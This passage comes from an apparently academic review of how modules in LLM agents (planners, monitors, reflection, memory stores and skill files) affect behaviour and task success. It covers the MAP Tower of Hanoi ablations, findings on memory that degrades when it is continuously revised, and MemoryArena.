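Some agents have modules for temporary states such as frustration as well as lasting traits. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) rates the frustration expressed in a model's text. Explicit statements about feeling stuck score 5 to 7, and a complete breakdown scores 10, the maximum. These scores measure expression, and a model could write that it is exasperated without changing what it does next.

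In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that a system has emotions only if it interprets its situation and that interpretation then reorganises how it processes information. They don't require a face, a racing heart or conscious feeling. In people, an emotion can narrow attention, speed up decisions and change what someone is trying to achieve. Anthropic has said that Claude has "functional emotions", which detect emotional situations and shape its output. Goldenberg and Gross accept that this description captures something real, but argue that Claude's emotional representations don't reorganise its processing in any of these ways.

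By this standard, a frustration module should count only if its output changes what the agent does next. The standard is useful but easy to meet superficially, because adding a sentence such as "Alice is frustrated" to the next prompt will probably change the continuation. For instance, COGENT's frustrated user asked for help sooner than its calm one, but this may only reflect a learned association between frustration and asking for help. Broader changes that no instruction described would be more convincing, such as Alice overlooking a message she would normally notice or settling for the first workable option.

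The experimenter also has to check that the module was in the intended state. Lan found cases where the emotion assigned to an agent differed from the one its module computed.

### A fairer test

A better experiment on Alice's agreeableness would put her in situations where agreeable people are known to behave differently from others, such as finding a stranger's umbrella or having to tell a colleague about a mistake. It would use a few dozen situations, so that small effects can add up, and none would repeat words from her description. Each would have its own conversation, with no questionnaire before it, and some would come after hours of unrelated talk.

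The experimenter would run Alice at several levels of agreeableness, with several wordings of each. Some versions would replace the adjectives with a neutral description of the same length, and others with a biography that implies the trait without naming it. If only the versions with adjectives behave differently, the model is probably responding to the words themselves.

The agent's behavior should be judged by people who don't know which version they are rating, and it is risky to use a language model instead. For one factor in Contreras's study, roughly how helpful and engaged a model is, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who relied on the language models' ratings would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

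Finally, researchers need to compare the results with those of real people who have the same range of questionnaire scores. If every highly agreeable version of Alice returned the umbrella and every disagreeable version kept it, the prompt would control her behaviour very well, but agreeableness would affect her behaviour more than it does in real people.

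## Effects of memory and reasoning modules on task success

Many agents are not built to imitate a character. An agent that repairs software succeeds if the software then works, whether or not a person would have repaired it the same way. Engineers also give these agents planners, monitors and memories, and they can test each module by removing it and counting how many tasks the agent still completes.

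### A planner made of six prompts

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, divided planning among six modules, all of which call GPT-4. Each has a prompt that describes its job, usually with two or three examples. They call the result the Modular Agentic Planner, or MAP, and compare five of the six modules to parts of the prefrontal cortex:

| Module | Job | Brain region |
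|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes two moves | |
| Monitor | Checks whether the moves obey the rules | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out the position after a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many moves remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Judges whether a goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

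One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and it can never go on a smaller one. Mondal and colleagues disguised the puzzle so that GPT-4 could not recall it from its training text. They replaced the pegs with lists and the disks with numbers, using 0 for the largest disk. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to a list in which every number is smaller.

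```
Start:         A = [0, 1, 2]   B = [ ]      C = [ ]
Intermediate:  A = [0]         B = [1, 2]   C = [ ]
Goal:          A = [ ]         B = [ ]      C = [0, 1, 2]
```

The TaskDecomposer produces the middle line, in which 1 and 2 are out of the way so that 0 can go to C. The Actor then proposes moving 2 to B or to C. The Predictor writes out the lists that would result, and the program looks one move further from each. If 2 has gone to C, 1 can go to B, which leaves one move to the intermediate goal. If 2 has gone to B, the Actor might propose putting 1 there as well. The Monitor would reject this because 1 is smaller than 2, and the Actor would have to try again. Putting 1 in C instead is legal but leaves three moves. If the Evaluator estimates these distances correctly, the program selects the move of 2 to C. The cycle repeats until the Orchestrator reports that the agent has reached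 the intermediate goal, and then starts again for the final one.

Mondal and colleagues used 24 three-disk problems with different starting positions, and a set of four-disk problems that were harder than any example in the prompts:

| Method | Calls per three-disk problem | Three disks solved | Four disks solved | Illegal moves, three disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 11% | 2% | 30% |
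| One prompt with two solved examples | 1 | 46% | 1% | 12% |
| The same, with reasoning in the examples | 1 | 42% | 5% | 22% |
| Tree of thought | 46 | 6% | 0% | 14% |
| MAP | 149 | 74% | 24% | 0% |

Tree of thought also searches through possible continuations, but has fewer specialised modules. Its low score suggests that extra calls alone don't explain MAP's success. A debate among several copies of GPT-4 solved 25% of the three-disk problems. A version of MAP that reused earlier answers solved 77% with just 42 calls.

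Part of the gain may have come from a hint in the TaskDecomposer's prompt, which explains a strategy that psychologists sometimes teach people. The solver clears away whatever is blocking the largest disk, then does the same for whatever is blocking those disks. Adding this hint to the single prompt without examples raised its score from 11% to 23%. The prompt with reasoning went from 42% to 50%, and the one with plain examples stayed at 46%.

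When Mondal and colleagues removed the TaskDecomposer, MAP solved 50% of the three-disk problems. Without tree search, it solved 32%. Without the Monitor, it solved 27%, and 31% of its moves were illegal. GPT-4 solved 46% with one prompt and two examples, more than MAP did without tree search or without the Monitor, so an incomplete set of modules may be worse than none. However, the difference between 32% and 46% is only three or four problems.

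MAP's advantage was also much smaller on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, with questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. It answered 87.7% correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single prompt with reasoning.

*Nature Communications* published a version of the work in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. According to its abstract, language models can often carry out each function separately but struggle to coordinate them. In the earlier version, Mondal and colleagues give a more practical reason for two of the modules, the Monitor and the Orchestrator, which they describe as "necessitated by weaknesses that LLMs display in the planning domain". If so, better models should need these modules less, even if the prefrontal cortex has counterparts of both.

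### Planning in a single call

Later models can plan much better than earlier ones, even without any modules. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems, such as restacking blocks and delivering packages. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In half of the tests, the researchers replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, so that the models could not use words like "drive" or "truck" as clues.

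| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

MAP solved 27.4% of another set of block problems with misleading names. These came from a benchmark with at most five blocks per problem, according to Corrêa and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 31 of 45 (69%) block problems with random names, from a set with up to 477 blocks per problem. The two tests differ, but the newer one is much harder.

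Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably comes from training for problems that require reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early models trained this way. Liu and colleagues describe MAP as an agent template with six modules and these models as templates with just one. They compare the models' long written reasoning to the think-aloud method, in which psychologists ask people to say what they are thinking while they solve a problem.

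This kind of training can replace a separate prompt in the following way. Given a problem x, the model first generates reasoning r and then an answer y:

r ~ p_θ(· | x),  y ~ p_θ(· | x, r).

A program scores the answer, and training changes the weights θ to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the reasoning in some attempts happens to check that each move is legal, those attempts reach a correct answer more often, so training makes such checks more common. After enough training, the model checks its moves without being prompted. It then does the Monitor's job within r, and no code has to copy a proposed move into a second prompt.

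Gemini's reasoning contains steps like those of MAP's modules. In the block problems, it often plans to put every block on the table before building the required stacks. Clearing the blocks onto the table is an intermediate goal like those the TaskDecomposer sets. Both systems can still use many tokens. MAP generated about 14,500 per three-disk problem, while Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a problem with random names.

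These results don't prove that training replaced the modules, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 probably differ in other ways. A direct test would run MAP with and without the Monitor, on the same model before and after reasoning training. If training replaces the Monitor, removing it should affect task success less after training than before.

The closest available evidence comes from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), which tested newer models inside a framework of planning agents. GPT-5-mini solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi problems alone and 91% in the framework. On a different planning task, the framework raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34%, matching the larger GPT-5 without the framework. GPT-5 gained less from the framework, rising from 34% to 40%.

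Reasoning models still fail if the puzzle is long enough. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Accuracy was high on small versions and often dropped by more than half beyond a certain size. The researchers interpret the sudden drop as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts.

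But their own formula suggests another explanation. Moving a full stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so if each move is correct with probability p, the chance of a perfect solution is about

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

With p = 0.999, the chance of making every move correctly is 99% for three disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. A model that is equally reliable at every step would therefore seem to fail suddenly as disks are added. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a ten-disk puzzle that used randomly labelled disks to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy fell as the required number of moves grew, as expected if small random errors accumulate.

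### Self-criticism saved for the next attempt

Even a model that reasons well has no information about an earlier session unless the program supplies it. Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an influential early method for applying lessons from failed attempts to later ones. After each failure, the model writes a criticism of what it did, which the program stores and includes in the prompt for the next attempt.

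For example, an agent might write a function that finds the largest number in a list, but the function crashes when tested on an empty list. The model writes "I did not handle an empty list; check for this first", and the prompt for its second attempt includes that sentence. According to Du, Reflexion solved 91% of a well-known set of programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

This method is closer to what people mean by reflection than Smallville's module of that name, because it starts from a failure and is meant to change what the agent does next. It also uses information from outside the model, which MAP's Monitor lacks. In the example, that information is the test result showing that the function crashed. A model with reasoning training might think of the empty list before running any test, and then it wouldn't need the stored criticism. But it would still need a record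 of anything it could learn only by trying, such as which of a company's servers is unreliable.

### Memories that get worse with each revision

Later systems combine what the agent has learned from many tasks into general lessons, which a language model revises as new experience arrives. This resembles what psychologists call consolidation in people. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that revising an agent's memory this way can make it perform worse than it would with no memory.

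Their clearest experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without a memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. When it processed all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds of revision. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round.

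They repeated this ten times with 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory, though not on every attempt. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of revisions and 38.5% after ten. They also report that the agent solved every puzzle at least once without memory but only 20 of the 33 after ten rounds. That comparison may be slightly unfair, because the puzzles were apparently chosen for having been solved without memory, but this doesn't explain the drop in accuracy between the first and tenth rounds.

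To find out which part of the process does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when updating its memory:

| How the memory changes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| It can only add lessons, with the old ones in its prompt | 50.0% |
| It can add and delete lessons but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It can only add lessons, without access to the old ones | 70.0% |
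| The program keeps the raw records | 76.6% |

These figures suggest that the influence of old lessons on new ones does more damage than rewriting, which Zhang and colleagues call the most damaging step. Forbidding edits raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well raised it by another 20 points. Allowing the model to delete lessons also helped a lot, presumably because it removed some bad ones. Even lessons written without access to the old ones were less useful than the raw records.

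A lesson can fail because it no longer includes the circumstances in which it applies. In one household simulation, some tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere, and others require it to clean the object first. Lessons from one type of task misled the agent in the other. In a simulated online shop, a stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking to the next page when it should have bought something. Removing that procedure increased the number of successful purchases.

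Repeated revision makes such losses worse. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each revision has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Du gives the example of a user who tells an agent on the first day never to call the production database directly. An instruction mentioned only once can easily disappear from a summary of hundreds of conversations, and forgetting this one could be disastrous.

More capable models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their own memories while solving ARC-AGI puzzles. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, reached 80% with it, and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, so memory still helped at the end. The other two models finished at or below their scores without memory.

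Rewriting is more likely to work when the model can process a complete set of similar cases at once. In the household simulation, writing lessons separately for each type of task worked better than combining all the types, and processing all the records together beat updating the lessons in batches by 17 to 38 points. A summary can also be enough when the details don't matter. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format three times, and an agent could conclude that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. But if one of those corrections applied only to documents for one client, the agent would need the original record to find that out.

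Keeping every record works only until the records become too long to include in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and writing general lessons only when there is a reason to. When they let an agent choose between keeping records and summarising them, it kept mostly raw records and usually did better than an agent forced to summarise at every step. An agent that could only keep or delete raw records did at least as well.

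### Full histories and memory systems

In *MemoryArena*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems on tasks that take several sessions. In one, the agent buys six products that have to go together. If it bought a 75-inch television in the first session, it must remember the size when choosing a stand in a later one. In another, it plans a group trip, and a new traveller might ask to have dinner with Rebecca on the second day. Other tasks include web searches that gain a new condition in each session, and proofs from research papers in which each step uses earlier results.

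One version of the agent had the full record of earlier sessions in its prompt. Others used a memory system that summarised or reorganised the record, or a search tool that retrieved parts of it. All the results below are for the same model, which the paper calls GPT-5-mini in some places and GPT-5.1-mini in others:

| Tasks fully solved | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Average |
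|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in the prompt | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
| Five memory systems, on average | 0% | 0% | 15% | 16% | 33% | 13% |
| Four retrieval systems, on average | 0% | 0% | 19% | 23% | 48% | 18% |

The memory systems did slightly worse overall than pasting in the full record, and they were slower. They helped in the web searches, whose records were by far the longest, averaging 122,000 tokens. He et al. report that external memory also helped consistently with mathematics and physics, but the table doesn't support this. There are only 20 physics problems, so the physics comparison is very imprecise.

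He et al. suggest two reasons why the memory systems did not help more. The systems return shortened or reordered text, which may be harder for the model to use than a complete record. The model also had no training in searching these systems or using what they return. In mathematics and travel planning, where exact details matter, performance fell more slowly over successive sessions with retrieval than with heavy summarising. This agrees with the results of Zhang et al.

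Poor memory only partly explains the very low scores. With the full record in its prompt, the agent made 58% of individual purchases correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all six right only about 4% of the time (0.58⁶). Even if it remembered the television's size, it could still choose the wrong stand by misreading the description.

### Notes, saved facts and skill files

Besides project rules and information from past conversations, many deployed agents keep skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of task. Researchers often describe all these with terms from the psychology of memory:

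| What the program keeps | Example | When it enters the prompt | Closest psychological term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project notes | The tests are in a separate folder | At the start of every session | Semantic memory |
| Saved facts about the user | Prefers dates as DD/MM/YYYY | In every conversation, or when relevant | Semantic memory |
| Records of past sessions | Friday's change broke the program | When a search finds them | Episodic memory |
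| Skill files | How to reorganise the code of a web page | When the task calls for it | Procedural memory |

In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) define a skill as a package with six parts: a condition for using it, instructions, limits on where it applies, the tools it needs, a procedure for carrying it out, and the intended result. The agent starts with only a short description of each skill, and the program adds the full instructions to the prompt when a task requires them. This lets an agent have hundreds of skills without filling its context window.

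The comparison with procedural memory is loose. In psychology, the term normally refers to abilities people can have without being able to explain them, such as riding a bicycle. A skill file is a written explanation that the model has to follow each time. Some skill files also contain code the agent can run, which is closer to an ability because the result doesn't depend on the model interpreting instructions correctly.

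Researchers don't use the terms "semantic memory" and "procedural memory" consistently. Badhe and colleagues call a model's weights semantic memory, whereas CoALA classes them as procedural. An engineer can build the same agent under either description. The label matters less than when a piece of text enters the prompt, who can change it, and whether anyone has checked it. For instance, Badhe and colleagues propose that a skill should run only if the agent already has permission to use every tool the skill requires. This rule doesn't depend on an analogy with human memory, and it prevents a malicious skill file from giving an agent new powers.

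The terms can still suggest useful designs. Zhang and colleagues took the idea of separate stores for events and general lessons from a theory of human memory, in which one system quickly records individual experiences and another slowly extracts what they have in common. Their experiments support the theory's principle that new lessons should not overwrite the evidence. The case for a second store is weaker, since agents did just as well with raw records alone.

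Human memory can also be a misleading guide. People gradually turn many experiences into general knowledge, but an agent need not do this after every task, because a computer can easily keep the exact original text. Some engineering needs also don't match any of the usual types of memory. For example, an agent halfway through a shopping task needs an up-to-date list of what it has bought and which requirements remain. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) proposes organising an agent's memory around the state of its task instead of the meaning of the stored text.

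Stored text also needs updating. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Large*, distinguish preparing a report from correcting a preference that should apply to all future reports. They argue that agents that work for the same person for a long time need to notice when a stored preference or procedure is out of date. Reasoning training cannot supply the new preference, but a better model may recognise sooner from the user's reaction that the old one no longer applies.

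### Modules that better models still need

A module is more likely to remain useful as models improve if it supplies information the model lacks than if it corrects mistakes a better model wouldn't make. Even a perfect reasoner with fixed weights would need project notes and saved facts, because its training couldn't have included what a user said yesterday.

MAP's TaskDecomposer, Predictor and Evaluator add no information of this kind. The puzzle description contains everything they use, and models trained to reason can now do much of the same work in a single call. Such modules may still be worth using with a small, cheap model. With MAP, Llama 3 70B solved 50% of the three-disk problems, slightly more than GPT-4 did with a single prompt and examples.

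Memory systems store records to supply information the model would otherwise lack, and summarise them to make up for a limited context window or a model that handles long prompts badly. Larger windows and better models should reduce the need for summaries in short projects. But an agent that works for someone for years will have to leave most of its records out of the prompt, so it will still need to select or summarise them.

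A checker can help even a very good model, because rare errors add up over a long task. If a model makes one mistake per thousand moves, it has about a 2% chance of completing a twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. A checker that caught nine out of ten mistakes in time to correct them would raise this to about 66%. The checker can be ordinary code instead of a language model. MAP's Monitor made about 46 calls to GPT-4 per problem to apply two simple rules that a few lines of code could apply without error.
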